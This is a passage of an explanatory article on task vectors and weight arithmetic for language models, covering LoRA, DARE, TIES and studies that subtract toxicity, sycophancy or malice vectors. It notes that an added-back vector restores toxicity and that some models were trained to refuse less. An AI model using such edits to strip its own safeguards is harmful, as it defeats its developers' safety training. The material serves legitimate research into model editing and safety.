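# Task Vectors and Weight Arithmetic for Adding, Removing and Restoring Alignment Traits in Language Models

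## What is a task vector, and what can be done with it?

Task arithmetic changes how a neural network behaves by adding and subtracting sets of weights, without further training. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after a round of training and its weights before. Researchers can add this vector to a model to transfer what the training taught, subtract it to push the model's behavior in the opposite direction, or scale it to make the effect stronger or weaker. The best-known early results concern image classifiers. Researchers have since applied the method to language models, particularly to traits that developers would like to control, such as toxicity, flattery of the user and willingness to help with harmful requests.

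### Weights, and how training changes them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the adjustable numbers in that chain. A large language model has billions of them. Two models with the same architecture (the layout of the chain) can differ only in their weights, so anything a model learns in training must be stored in the weights.

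In pre-training, a language model starts with random weights and predicts the next word over an enormous body of text, while an algorithm slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Fine-tuning continues from the pre-trained weights on a smaller, narrower dataset, such as maths problems or medical records, and changes the weights only slightly. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, measured this change in several language models and found that ordinary fine-tuning on examples usually changed a weight by no more than about 0.002.

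Alignment training is fine-tuning that aims to make a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Developers show the model examples of good conduct or reward it for answers that human judges prefer. Like other fine-tuning, this changes the numbers that make up the model's weights, which is why researchers thought of applying the arithmetic to it.

Many of the models in later sections were fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the pre-trained weights and trained only a small correction to some of the weight matrices (the tables in which a network stores its weights). For a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns a matrix B with d rows and r columns and a matrix A with r rows and k columns. The model then uses W₀ + BA in place of W₀. The number r, called the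 rank, is much smaller than d and k. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, a square matrix of side 12,288 holds about 151 million weights, while B and A at rank 4 hold fewer than 100,000 in total. LoRA reduced the file for each specialised version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Hu and colleagues also pointed out that a user can switch tasks by subtracting BA and adding the product of a different pair, which is already weight arithmetic. Subtracting a LoRA requires flipping the sign of only one of its two matrices, because flipping both leaves BA unchanged.

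### The definition, and an example with three weights

Write θ_pre for the pre-trained weights, laid out as one long list, and θ_ft for the same list after fine-tuning. The task vector, or weight delta, is

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

with the subtraction done entry by entry. To edit a model whose weights are θ, one computes

θ_new = θ + λτ

where λ is the scaling coefficient, a single number that sets the strength of the edit. A model with only three weights is enough to see all of it.

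| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.7 |
| Task vector τ | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Pre-trained + 0.5τ | 1.1 | −0.5 | 1.85 |
| Pre-trained + 2τ | 1.4 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| Pre-trained − τ (negation) | 0.8 | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| A second task vector τ′ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pre-trained + τ + τ′ (addition) | 1.3 | −0.1 | 1.8 |

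With λ = 1, the sum is the fine-tuned model. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate along the straight line between the two models. Doubling the vector or subtracting it extrapolates past one end of that line, to weights that no training run visited. The definition doesn't guarantee that those weights form a working network, so researchers have to test them. They usually choose λ by trying several values and testing each on held-out data.

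A task vector can also be added to any model with the same architecture, not just the pre-trained model from which it came. Much of the alignment work depends on this, for instance when researchers take a vector from one fine-tuned model and add it to another.

### Negation, addition and analogy

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues named the method and introduced its three standard operations in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). Most of their experiments used CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images to text descriptions. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight classification tasks, including handwritten digits, traffic signs, car models and satellite photographs, which gave them one task vector per task.

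Negation subtracts a task vector to weaken what the fine-tuning taught. This is useful only if it leaves the model's other abilities intact, so Ilharco and colleagues also measured accuracy on a control task, which is unrelated to the edited behaviour and is used to detect unintended damage. They used ImageNet, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs. On the largest model, ViT-L/14, negation cut average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

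The loss on ImageNet was small partly because the experimenters used the largest λ that kept at least 95% of the original control accuracy. The main result is how far accuracy on the target tasks fell within that limit. Random vectors of the same size as the task vectors, layer by layer, also left ImageNet accuracy at 72.9% but lowered target accuracy only to 60.9%, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the target, lowered target accuracy further, to 3.9%, but also reduced ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

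Individual tasks varied widely around this average. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 2.7% on handwritten digits, but only from 68.3% to 50.8% on scene recognition. Ilharco and colleagues noticed that subtraction reduced accuracy most on the tasks where fine-tuning had increased it most. They inferred that if a model already shows a behaviour strongly, fine-tuning adds little, so the task vector has no meaningful direction and subtracting it has little effect. This is a drawback in a method for removing unwanted behaviours. They also subtracted a toxicity vector from the language model GPT-2, and the next section begins with that experiment.

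Adding task vectors puts several skills into one model. The percentages here are the model's accuracy on each task divided by that of the specialist model for the task, so that tasks of different difficulty can be compared. Adding two vectors kept 98.9% of specialist accuracy on average. When all eight vectors were available, the best sum reached 91.2% across the eight tasks, against 99.4% for a model trained on all eight datasets together. Addition takes less computation than joint training, but it becomes a worse substitute as the number of tasks grows. Merged pairs of text models that other people had fine-tuned and posted online kept 96.7%, which is perhaps more impressive because nobody had trained those models to be merged.

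Ilharco and colleagues observed that vectors for different tasks were close to orthogonal (at right angles), with a cosine similarity near zero, and speculated that this is why they can be added without spoiling one another. For the two vectors in the table above, multiplying entry by entry and summing gives 0.02 + 0 − 0.03 = −0.01, and the cosine similarity is about −0.07. The exceptions were related tasks. Vectors for tasks that involve reading digits resembled one another, as did those for two satellite-image tasks. Orthogonality is a rather weak explanation for why addition works, because two random directions in a space of millions of dimensions are also nearly always close to orthogonal. The later discussion of theory covers weight disentanglement, a stricter condition about outputs.

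Analogy is the most surprising of the operations. If A is to B as C is to D, then

τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

and one can build a vector for D without training on D. In a small demonstration with 50 web images each of kings, queens, men and women, Ilharco and colleagues built the vector for "king" as queen + (man − woman). The largest CLIP model went from 0% to 100% on kings without having trained on a single picture of one, and ImageNet accuracy dropped by one point. Smaller models did less well; the smallest got 30%.

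More practical cases gave smaller gains. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp data, researchers took a sentiment vector trained on Amazon reviews, added a language-modelling vector for Yelp and subtracted one for Amazon. This raised the accuracy of the text model T5-small from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% from training on labelled Yelp reviews. The large version gained only 0.1 points. *Zero-Shot Synthetic-to-Real Handwritten Text Recognition via Task Analogies* (2026) uses the same operation. It takes the shift from computer-generated to real handwriting in Italian and applies it to a Spanish model trained only on computer-generated handwriting.

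Task arithmetic grew out of earlier work on averaging weights. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, averaged points along a single training run, an idea they traced to work on optimisation by Ruppert in 1988 and by Polyak and Juditsky in 1992. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, then averaged models from separate fine-tuning runs and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time. Adding two task vectors with λ = 0.5 gives exactly the average of the two fine-tuned models, so task arithmetic was new mainly because it introduced subtraction and combinations outside the region between the models.

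### Cleaning up vectors before adding them

Task vectors that are nearly orthogonal can still conflict at individual weights. In the table, τ lowers the third weight by 0.3 and τ′ raises it by 0.1, so they partly cancel. Safety papers repeatedly use two clean-up steps to reduce this interference.

DARE ("drop and rescale"), introduced by Yu and colleagues, sets each entry of a task vector to zero at random with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, roughly one entry in ten remains, ten times as large. In a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, the task vector changes the i-th output by the sum of Δw_ij·x_j over all inputs j. DARE keeps each term with probability 1 − p and multiplies it by 1/(1 − p) if kept, so the expected change in the output stays the same. Two sparse task vectors rarely change the same weights, so they may interfere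 less when combined.

Yu and colleagues found that they could discard 90% of a task vector's entries, and 99% in the largest models, with little loss of ability. Without rescaling the remaining entries, discarding even 30% or 40% did noticeable harm. But rescaling preserves the original values only on average. Any single random draw deviates from that average, and the deviations tend to be larger when the entries are larger. This is consistent with their finding that the method no longer worked after continued pre-training, which moves weights by around 0.03.

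*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIES, which selects entries by size and sign. TIES first trims each task vector to its largest entries, typically the top 20%, which was enough to preserve performance in the paper's experiments. Then, for each weight, it adds up the positive changes and the negative changes across the models and picks the sign with the larger total. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign. At the third weight of the example, −0.3 outweighs +0.1, so TIES keeps −0.3 and discards +0.1, whereas a plain sum gives −0.2. Sign conflicts occurred even between two models and became more common with each model added.

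When Yadav and colleagues could tune on validation data, TIES beat plain task arithmetic by 0.7 to 3.6 points, depending on the model. With fixed settings, it usually won but lost by 3.5 points on one text model. TIES did less well in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025), which compared six merging methods on sixteen benchmarks, using four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. Plain task arithmetic was the only method that reliably improved on the base model, mostly by less than 1%. TIES stayed close to the base model, but the researchers ran it with a scaling coefficient of 0.1, against 1 for plain addition, which may largely explain the result. They also tested for general improvement from a varied set of models, which is harder than transferring one chosen skill.

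### Why the models must share a starting point

Adding weights entry by entry works only if weight number 5,000, for example, does the same job in both models. There is no reason to expect this of two models trained separately. A layer might have two units, one that responds to edges and one that responds to colours. If we swap them, along with the weights leading in and out, the network computes the same function from a different list of numbers. In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) point out that a network with L layers of n such units each has (n!)^L equivalent orderings. Separate training runs will settle on unrelated orderings, so adding their weights mixes edges with colours. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model avoid this problem because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that each unit keeps its role. Song and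 Zheng regard this shared start as the most important condition for merging.

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) tested networks at points along the straight line between the weights of two trained image models. When both models had been fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, performance held up along the whole line. When both had been trained from random weights, performance broke down in the middle, even if they had started from the same random weights. The two models therefore need to share a pre-trained starting point, not just any starting point, for performance to hold up between them.

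The restriction has begun to loosen. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) record how fine-tuning changes a model's similarity scores between images and text prompts, then solve for an edit that produces the same shift in a different model. This kept 74 to 80 percent of the gain that the receiving model's own records would have given. However, the method transfers only a description of the effect, and it was tested on image–text and audio–text models, not chatbots. For language models, the working rule is still that all the vectors being added should come from the same base model.

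Alignment researchers have used task vectors in three ways. They remove a trait by training a model to show it, then subtracting the resulting task vector. They restore a trait, usually safety that later fine-tuning has weakened, by adding back the difference in weights between a safe model and an unsafe one. They also merge a careful model with a capable one, hoping the result will be both. These uses are more demanding than the image experiments because toxicity or dishonesty can affect a model's answer to any prompt, whereas a classifier's skill at reading digits matters only for images that contain them.

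## Can toxicity be removed by subtracting weights?

Subtracting a toxicity vector from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, cut toxic outputs to a sixth of the original number and barely affected the model's command of English. The same operation worked less well on Llama-2-7B, a larger model from Meta, because the vector also carried abilities that the model needed. Much of the later work has focused on separating the toxic part of the vector from the rest.

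### The GPT-2 experiment

Ilharco and colleagues first made GPT-2 Large more toxic by fine-tuning it on toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million reader comments, each with a toxicity score between 0 and 1. They used only the comments that scored above 0.8 and trained on them for five passes with ordinary next-word prediction. The fine-tuned model produced toxic text 57% of the time. They then subtracted its toxicity vector from the original model.

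To measure toxicity, they had each model write 1,000 continuations of the phrase "I don't care if this is controversial", which makes toxic text more likely, and scored them with an automatic classifier called Detoxify. The control task was perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model assigned probabilities p₁, …, p_N to the N words that actually came next, then

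perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ )

A perplexity of 16 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better.

| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
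| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |

As in the image experiments, the experimenters used the largest scaling coefficient that stayed within a set limit. Here the limit was a 0.5 rise in perplexity, so the perplexity of 16.9 mostly reflects that choice. The random vector changed nothing.

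Fine-tuning on clean comments, the obvious alternative, did worse on both measures. It produced 18 toxic outputs in 1,000, compared with 8 for subtracting weights. That difference is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

Subtraction helped smaller versions of GPT-2 less. It cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.3% to 1.8% in the medium model and from 3.7% to 2.5% in the small one. A random vector lowered the small model's share to 3.2%, which is hard to distinguish from 2.5% with only 1,000 samples. Ilharco and colleagues also used a different classifier to test the models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic text. Toxicity fell there too, but a good deal of it remained on the 1,200 most difficult prompts.

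### Why gradient ascent wrecked the model

Gradient ascent, which trains the original model directly to avoid toxic text, destroyed GPT-2's ability to produce language. This is a reason to train a model to be toxic and then subtract the resulting weight changes, even though that seems more roundabout.

Writing out the steps shows why. Let L be the loss on the toxic comments, meaning the average of −log p over their words, and let η be the size of each training step. In its simplest form, fine-tuning moves the weights by −η∇L(θₜ) at each step t. The toxicity vector is the sum of these moves, so subtracting it gives

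θ_new = θ_pre + λη Σ ∇L(θₜ)

Gradient ascent gives

θ_new = θ_pre + η Σ ∇L(θ′ₜ)

The two formulas are nearly the same, and their first steps are identical apart from λ. After that, fine-tuning computes gradients on models θₜ that are getting better at writing toxic comments, while gradient ascent computes them on models θ′ₜ that are getting worse. The fine-tuned models remain fluent, and their gradients tend to shrink as they fit the data. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the loss cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit. Toxic comments also consist mostly of ordinary words in an ordinary order, so a model can make them very improbable by making English text in general improbable.

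This suggests that gradient ascent moves the weights in a useful direction but too far. In image experiments, Ilharco and colleagues found that moving only part of the way from the original weights towards the gradient-ascent weights gave a better trade-off between forgetting the target and keeping other abilities than subtraction did. They recommended this approach for models that already show the unwanted behaviour strongly. The comparison in the table is therefore a little unfair to gradient ascent, because the experimenters tuned the size of the subtraction but used the full gradient-ascent update.

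### Subtracting a LoRA

GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Later researchers used instruction-following models, and many fine-tuned them with LoRA.

*Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) first repeated the GPT-2 Large experiment to compare full fine-tuning with LoRA. The original model produced toxic text 5.8% of the time. Subtracting a toxicity vector from full fine-tuning reduced this to 2.0% and raised perplexity from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a toxic LoRA reduced it to 0.1% and raised perplexity only to 16.7.

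Subtracting the LoRA lowered toxicity more, even though adding it had raised toxicity less. The model wrote toxic text 34% of the time with the toxic LoRA added, compared with 50% after full fine-tuning. In the image experiments, subtraction had instead worked best where fine-tuning had raised performance most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a LoRA changes far fewer weights and so is less likely to disturb anything else. That would explain the better perplexity. It would also explain some of the lower toxicity, because an edit that does less damage can use a larger coefficient. They subtracted the whole LoRA but only half of the full fine-tuning vector.

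They then tried the method on Alpaca-LoRA, a version of Meta's LLaMA model that follows instructions. ChatGPT wrote instructions to which toxic comments from Civil Comments could be the answers, which gave them 26,792 training examples. They started from Alpaca-LoRA's weights θ₁, trained on these examples to reach θ_toxic, and computed

θ_new = θ₁ − λ(θ_toxic − θ₁) = (1 + λ)θ₁ − λθ_toxic

with λ = 0.4. The vector here runs from the instruction-following model to the toxic one. Had they measured it from the original LLaMA, it would have included the ability to follow instructions, and they would have subtracted that too.

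The edited model gave 6 toxic responses to 100 toxic instructions, down from 20 for the original. Human judges preferred the edited model's responses to these instructions 36% of the time and the original's 24% of the time, with the rest ties. On 100 harmless instructions, they slightly favored the original, preferring its responses 31% of the time and the edited model's 27%, and the average helpfulness rating from GPT-4 fell from 7.87 to 7.63. The samples are small, but the results are consistent with a modest loss of ordinary helpfulness.

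### Separating the harm from the skill

A model needs language skills to write fluent insults. If the harmful vector contains some of those skills, subtracting it removes them too. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* about models trained to give false answers, which need grammar and narrative logic to make things up convincingly. They found that answers became repetitive and less accurate as they increased the coefficient.

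Their remedy, Ext-Sub ("extraction before subtraction"), uses a helpful LoRA trained on normal instructions and a harmful one trained on bad answers. For each row of the weight matrices, let v⁺ be the helpful LoRA's row and v⁻ the harmful LoRA's row, and let a and b be v⁺ and v⁻ scaled to length 1. The method treats a + b, the direction halfway between them, as general ability. It splits v⁻ into a part along that direction and a remainder, then subtracts only the remainder from v⁺.

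The remainder turns out to have a simple form. The part of v⁻ along a + b is ½|v⁻|(a + b), which leaves

remainder = ½|v⁻|(b − a)

If the two rows have the same length, this is half of v⁻ − v⁺, and the new row is (1 + λ/2)v⁺ − (λ/2)v⁻, which has the same form as Zhang and colleagues' formula for Alpaca-LoRA. So Ext-Sub subtracts the contrast between a harmful model and a helpful one. That may well be sensible, but it doesn't detect general ability in any deep sense. Even if the rows were at right angles and had nothing in common, Ext-Sub would count about 71% of the harmful row's length as general.

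The gains in truthfulness were small. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, LLaMA-7B with one helpful LoRA chose the correct answer 33.3% of the time. Direct subtraction raised this to 33.5% at its best coefficient, 0.2, and Ext-Sub raised it to 36.0% at a coefficient of 2. With a helpful LoRA trained on a different set of instructions, direct subtraction raised the score from 31.3% to 32.4%, and Ext-Sub raised it to 32.7%. Ext-Sub's clearest advantage is that its coefficient can be much larger before the text deteriorates.

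A more elaborate attempt came from Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethos*. They fine-tuned a model on non-toxic comments and took the singular value decomposition of its weights, W = USVᵀ, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each with one input direction and one output direction. They then expressed the toxicity vector ΔW in terms of the same directions by computing UᵀΔWV. Their assumption was that the model already has plenty of general knowledge, so fine-tuning will change it little, and large entries must represent something new. They set every entry below 3% of the largest to zero, converted the result back and subtracted it. They also kept the change produced by the non-toxic fine-tuning, so the full edit is

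θ_new = θ_pre + τ_nontoxic − λτ_filtered

The results on Meta's OPT-1.3B show which part of the method reduced toxicity. All the edits used λ = 0.6.

| OPT-1.3B | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.5% | 12.5 |
| Plain subtraction | 1.0% | 16.6 |
| Filter, without the non-toxic vector | 1.5% | 16.6 |
| Non-toxic vector, without the filter | 1.0% | 12.7 |
| Both (Ethos) | 0.0% | 12.6 |

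The filter alone achieved nothing. Adding the non-toxic vector repaired nearly all the damage to perplexity, with or without the filter. Gao and colleagues say the non-toxic vector matters because it lines up the directions used in the decomposition, but that can't be the main reason, because the version without a filter doesn't use the decomposition. A simpler explanation is that both vectors contain whatever a model learns from reading online comments, toxic or not, so adding one and subtracting the other cancels much of what they share. The filter also added little on Alpaca-7B, where toxic responses fell from 21 out of 200 to 12 without the filter and to 10 with it.

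The comparison also favors Ethos somewhat. Plain subtraction started to damage OPT-1.3B badly once the coefficient passed 0.5, and the table uses 0.6. Ilharco and colleagues chose the coefficient by setting a limit on perplexity, which here would have led to a smaller coefficient and slightly more toxicity.

### Estimating the shared part from many models

These methods compare the harmful model with a single harmless one. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) instead used a collection of harmless models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on toxic text and gathered versions of the same model that people had posted online after training them on subjects such as physics, clinical notes and the Roman Empire. Whatever the toxic vector has in common with the vectors of these models is unlikely to be toxicity, so they removed the shared part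 and subtracted the rest.

The geometry is like that of a room, where the floor and a wall are planes that meet along a line. Projecting an arrow onto the wall and then onto the floor leaves it unchanged if it lies along that line, but reduces it to zero if it points straight up. Together, the two projections keep only the directions that both planes share.

For weight matrices, the counterpart of each plane is the column space, the set of all outputs that the matrix can produce. Damirchi and colleagues proceeded as follows for each layer:

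1. Decompose each task vector's weight matrix as Wᵢ = UᵢSᵢVᵢᵀ and form Pᵢ = UᵢUᵢᵀ, which projects onto its column space.
2. Multiply the projections together and find the eigenvectors of the product, which are the directions that it only stretches or shrinks. The eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. For two task vectors, an eigenvalue of 1 marks a direction that both contain, and 0 marks one that the projections wipe out.
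3. Treat every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.85 as shared. For two task vectors, this allows directions up to about 23 degrees apart.
4. Project the toxic vector onto the shared directions and subtract the result from it. The remainder is the unique component.

They then subtracted the unique component from Llama-2-7B. The procedure makes sense only if each task vector's column space is smaller than the full output space. If a task vector could change the output in every direction, projecting onto its column space would change nothing, and every direction would count as shared.

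The table shows toxicity on two benchmarks (lower is better) and average accuracy on four control tasks, which cover mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and multilingual questions. Model Surgery is an earlier method that uses a classifier on the model's activations to find which rows of the weight matrices to edit.

| Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
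| Original model | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole toxic vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |
| Unique component subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 or 34.7 |

The last row has two control figures because the experimenters made a separate toxic vector from each benchmark. Subtracting the whole vector reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts but hardly at all on ToxiGen, which tests for hate speech, including kinds that use no offensive words. It also cut accuracy on the reasoning test from 39.0% to 30.1%. After removing the shared part from the vector, the experimenters reduced toxicity on both benchmarks, and results on the control tasks worsened by one or two points. The paper reports a 47% reduction on ToxiGen, but the drop is 47 points, or 59% of the original level. The remaining score of 32 is still far from that of a clean model.

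Two further tests support the idea that the shared part was the problem. Accuracy on the control tasks fell least when the experimenters estimated the shared part from the whole collection of models, and most when they used only two chat models. Accuracy also fell sharply at large coefficients when they raised the threshold for counting a direction as shared, which left more of the shared part in the vector.

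The method depends on what is in the collection. Damirchi and colleagues included two "uncensored" models, which other developers had trained to refuse less. Any harmful tendency these models have in common with the toxic vector would count as shared, so the edit would leave it in place. They also took their figures for competing methods from the Model Surgery paper, so differences in training recipe could account for part of the gap between the rows. How an unwanted task relates to the tasks one wants to keep also matters in the theory of task arithmetic, which a later section covers.

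Other researchers subtract from the model's activations instead of its weights. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) identifies a few directions in the model's final layer that most affect the probability of toxic words. While the model runs, the method replaces the layer's activations h with h − βPh, where P projects onto those directions and β sets the strength. This needs no toxic copy of the model, and setting β to zero restores the original behaviour. But the operator has to apply the correction for every word the model writes, whereas an edit to the weights is permanent and adds no computation at run time.

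### Sensitivity to the training run

Two teams ran nominally the same experiment on GPT-2 Large, with full fine-tuning on Civil Comments entries with toxicity scores above 0.8 and a final perplexity of 16.9. Ilharco and colleagues ended with 0.8% toxic outputs, and Zhang and colleagues with 2.0%. Their original models also scored differently, at 4.8% and 5.8%, so differences in sampling or prompts may explain some of the gap. Differences in the training recipe could also contribute.

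*NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2024) measured that sensitivity on CLIP, the image model from the original experiments. The researchers fine-tuned it many times on the same data with different settings, such as how much the training images were randomly distorted, and subtracted each resulting vector. Accuracy on the task the model was meant to forget varied by up to 15 percentage points. A published result for a single vector may therefore depend heavily on how many settings the researchers tried.

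NegMerge combines the vectors from all the training runs, keeping a weight's change only if every run moved that weight in the same direction. If three runs changed a weight by +0.1, +0.2 and +0.3, it keeps the average, +0.2. If one of the changes was negative, it sets that weight's entry in the merged vector to zero. This rule is stricter than that of TIES, which uses the majority sign. The runs shared a task but differed in their settings, so a consistent change probably reflects the task and an inconsistent one the settings. With 30 runs, NegMerge kept only 5 to 10% of the entries.

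On the smallest CLIP model, subtracting the best single vector reduced average accuracy on the eight target tasks to 23.6%. A plain average of all the vectors reduced it to 22.5%, and NegMerge to 20.8%. Accuracy on ImageNet was about the same in all three cases. TIES reduced target accuracy to 26.2%, a worse result than the best single vector. To test their reasoning, Kim and colleagues also subtracted only the entries on which the runs disagreed. Accuracy on car models was then 40.2%, compared with 27.4% when they subtracted only the entries on which the runs agreed.

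NegMerge also saves testing time because it needs only one search for a good coefficient instead of one per model. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work on language models but tested it only on images. Its gain over a plain average is also small compared with the 15-point spread between recipes, so for toxicity the more useful lesson may be to report results from several training runs.

### What a toxicity classifier can show

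Nearly all the toxicity figures above come from automatic classifiers, which can mislead when a model is broken. In the GPT-2 experiment, the model ruined by gradient ascent had 0.0% toxic outputs, but its average toxicity score was 0.45, far above the original model's 0.06. The percentage counts only texts that score above a cut-off, which Zhang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues set at 0.8, and the ruined model's outputs apparently scored below it. Smaller GPT-2 models ruined in the same way had an average score of 0.00. Neither measure means much for a model that can't write, so toxicity scores are of little use without results from a control task.

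Classifiers also make systematic mistakes. *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (2021) describes a common one, which is that they tend to flag harmless sentences that mention protected groups or use speech patterns associated with them, because such sentences often appear alongside abuse in the training data. A model could therefore improve its score by avoiding any mention of these groups, which would be a poor way to make it less toxic. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles might not reveal the change.

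The classifier judges the wording of a text, so calm and polite instructions for hurting someone could pass. Researchers usually test for such harm by checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and subtracting a harm vector to restore refusals is part of the work on repairing safety after fine-tuning. A low score on one set of prompts also doesn't mean that the model has lost the ability to produce toxic text. GPT-2 still has that ability after the subtraction, in the sense that anyone who has the toxicity vector can add it back and recover the original weights.

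The evidence for subtraction is cleaner for kinds of unlearning that can be measured without a classifier. Gao and colleagues tested whether GPT-Neo, an openly available language model, could recite passages from its own training data. Given the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a passage, the version with 1.3 billion weights reproduced the next 50 exactly 44.7% of the time. Fine-tuning it further on those passages and subtracting the resulting vector cut the rate to 3.8%, while perplexity rose from 11.3 to 11.8. A similarly sized GPT-2, which never trained on that dataset, scored 1.9%. The Ethos filter gave no advantage here, with a rate of 4.4%. Exact recitation is a much narrower target than toxicity, however.

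## Can traits such as sycophancy or malice be turned up and down?

Yes, researchers can move a model's scores for such traits across most of a 100-point scale on questionnaire-style tests. They have done this in small chat models with vectors for malice, hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with whatever they think). Some of these edits left the models' other abilities nearly intact, but others destroyed their ability to solve school maths problems.

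A trait is harder than a task to capture in a vector. A task such as classifying satellite photographs has a dataset with correct labels, but there is no such dataset for malice, which could appear in a reply about anything from a recipe to a tax return. Researchers usually make their own examples by telling a model to play a malicious character and recording its answers. A vector trained on those answers will also capture their subject, format and tone.

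### Ordinary task vectors for personality

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) used plain task vectors for the Big Five personality traits. They fine-tuned Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times, once for a high and once for a low version of each trait, on 10,000 dialogues. They then asked each edited model the 44 items of a standard personality inventory as interview questions, and a GPT model rated the answers from 1 to 5. Its ratings correlated at 0.92 with human ratings.

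The strength of a single trait closely followed the scaling coefficient, with a correlation above 0.9 between coefficient and score for coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, while a rival method that adjusts the activations of individual neurons produced a range of only 3.0 to 4.2. The trait kept growing past a coefficient of 1. With the low-agreeableness vector at 1, the model wrote that it cared only about people who could help it reach its goal, and at 2 it called the reader a pawn. The vectors also worked on other models built from the same Llama model. They raised the extraversion score of a version trained to role-play as Beethoven from 2.4 to 3.9, and vectors trained on English dialogues shifted the personality of Korean and Chinese versions.

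Subtraction was less successful.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| "High" vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| "Low" vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Subtracting a "low" vector should raise the trait. Sun and colleagues write that it did, but in their figures all five scores ended below the original model's. The edited models also began answering that, as AIs, they had no feelings.

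The likely reason is that all ten training sets taught the model to talk like a person with a personality. Suppose the high vector is c + t and the low vector is c − t, where c is the shared part and t is the trait. Subtracting the low vector then adds t but also removes c. If effects on the score add up, the extraversion figures imply that c raised the score by 0.75 points and t by only 0.70. Sun and colleagues explain the result in much the same way, and found cosine similarities above 0.3 among the ten vectors.

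### Contrastive weight vectors

The algebra suggests a remedy, which is to train one model to show the trait and another to show its opposite, then take the difference:

θ₊ − θ₋ = (θ_pre + c + t) − (θ_pre + c − t) = 2t

Fierro and Roger proposed this contrastive weight vector in 2025. The subtraction cancels the pre-trained weights and anything learned in both training runs, such as question topics and the usual answer format. Ethos and Ext-Sub, from the work on toxicity, use a similar contrast.

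How well the cancellation works depends on how closely the two training sets match apart from the trait. If the malicious answers are shorter than the kind ones, the vector also encodes brevity. A contrast between showing a trait and not showing it also doesn't teach a model when the trait is appropriate. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) applied the method to refusals, training one LoRA to refuse and another to comply. Adding the difference made models refuse harmful requests. But at matched rates of refusing harmful requests, it almost always made models refuse harmless requests more often than the paper's own method, which edits a small part of the network.

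### Training-free task vectors

Both kinds of vector require fine-tuning for every new trait. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, avoid this by starting from a steering vector, a direction that one adds to a model's internal activations while it runs. They convert it into a permanent change of weights as follows:

1. Write 20 questions, five system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that ask for the trait, and five that discourage it. Sample ten answers for each pairing of question and prompt.
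2. Have another model score the answers, and discard those that are incoherent or don't fit their instruction.
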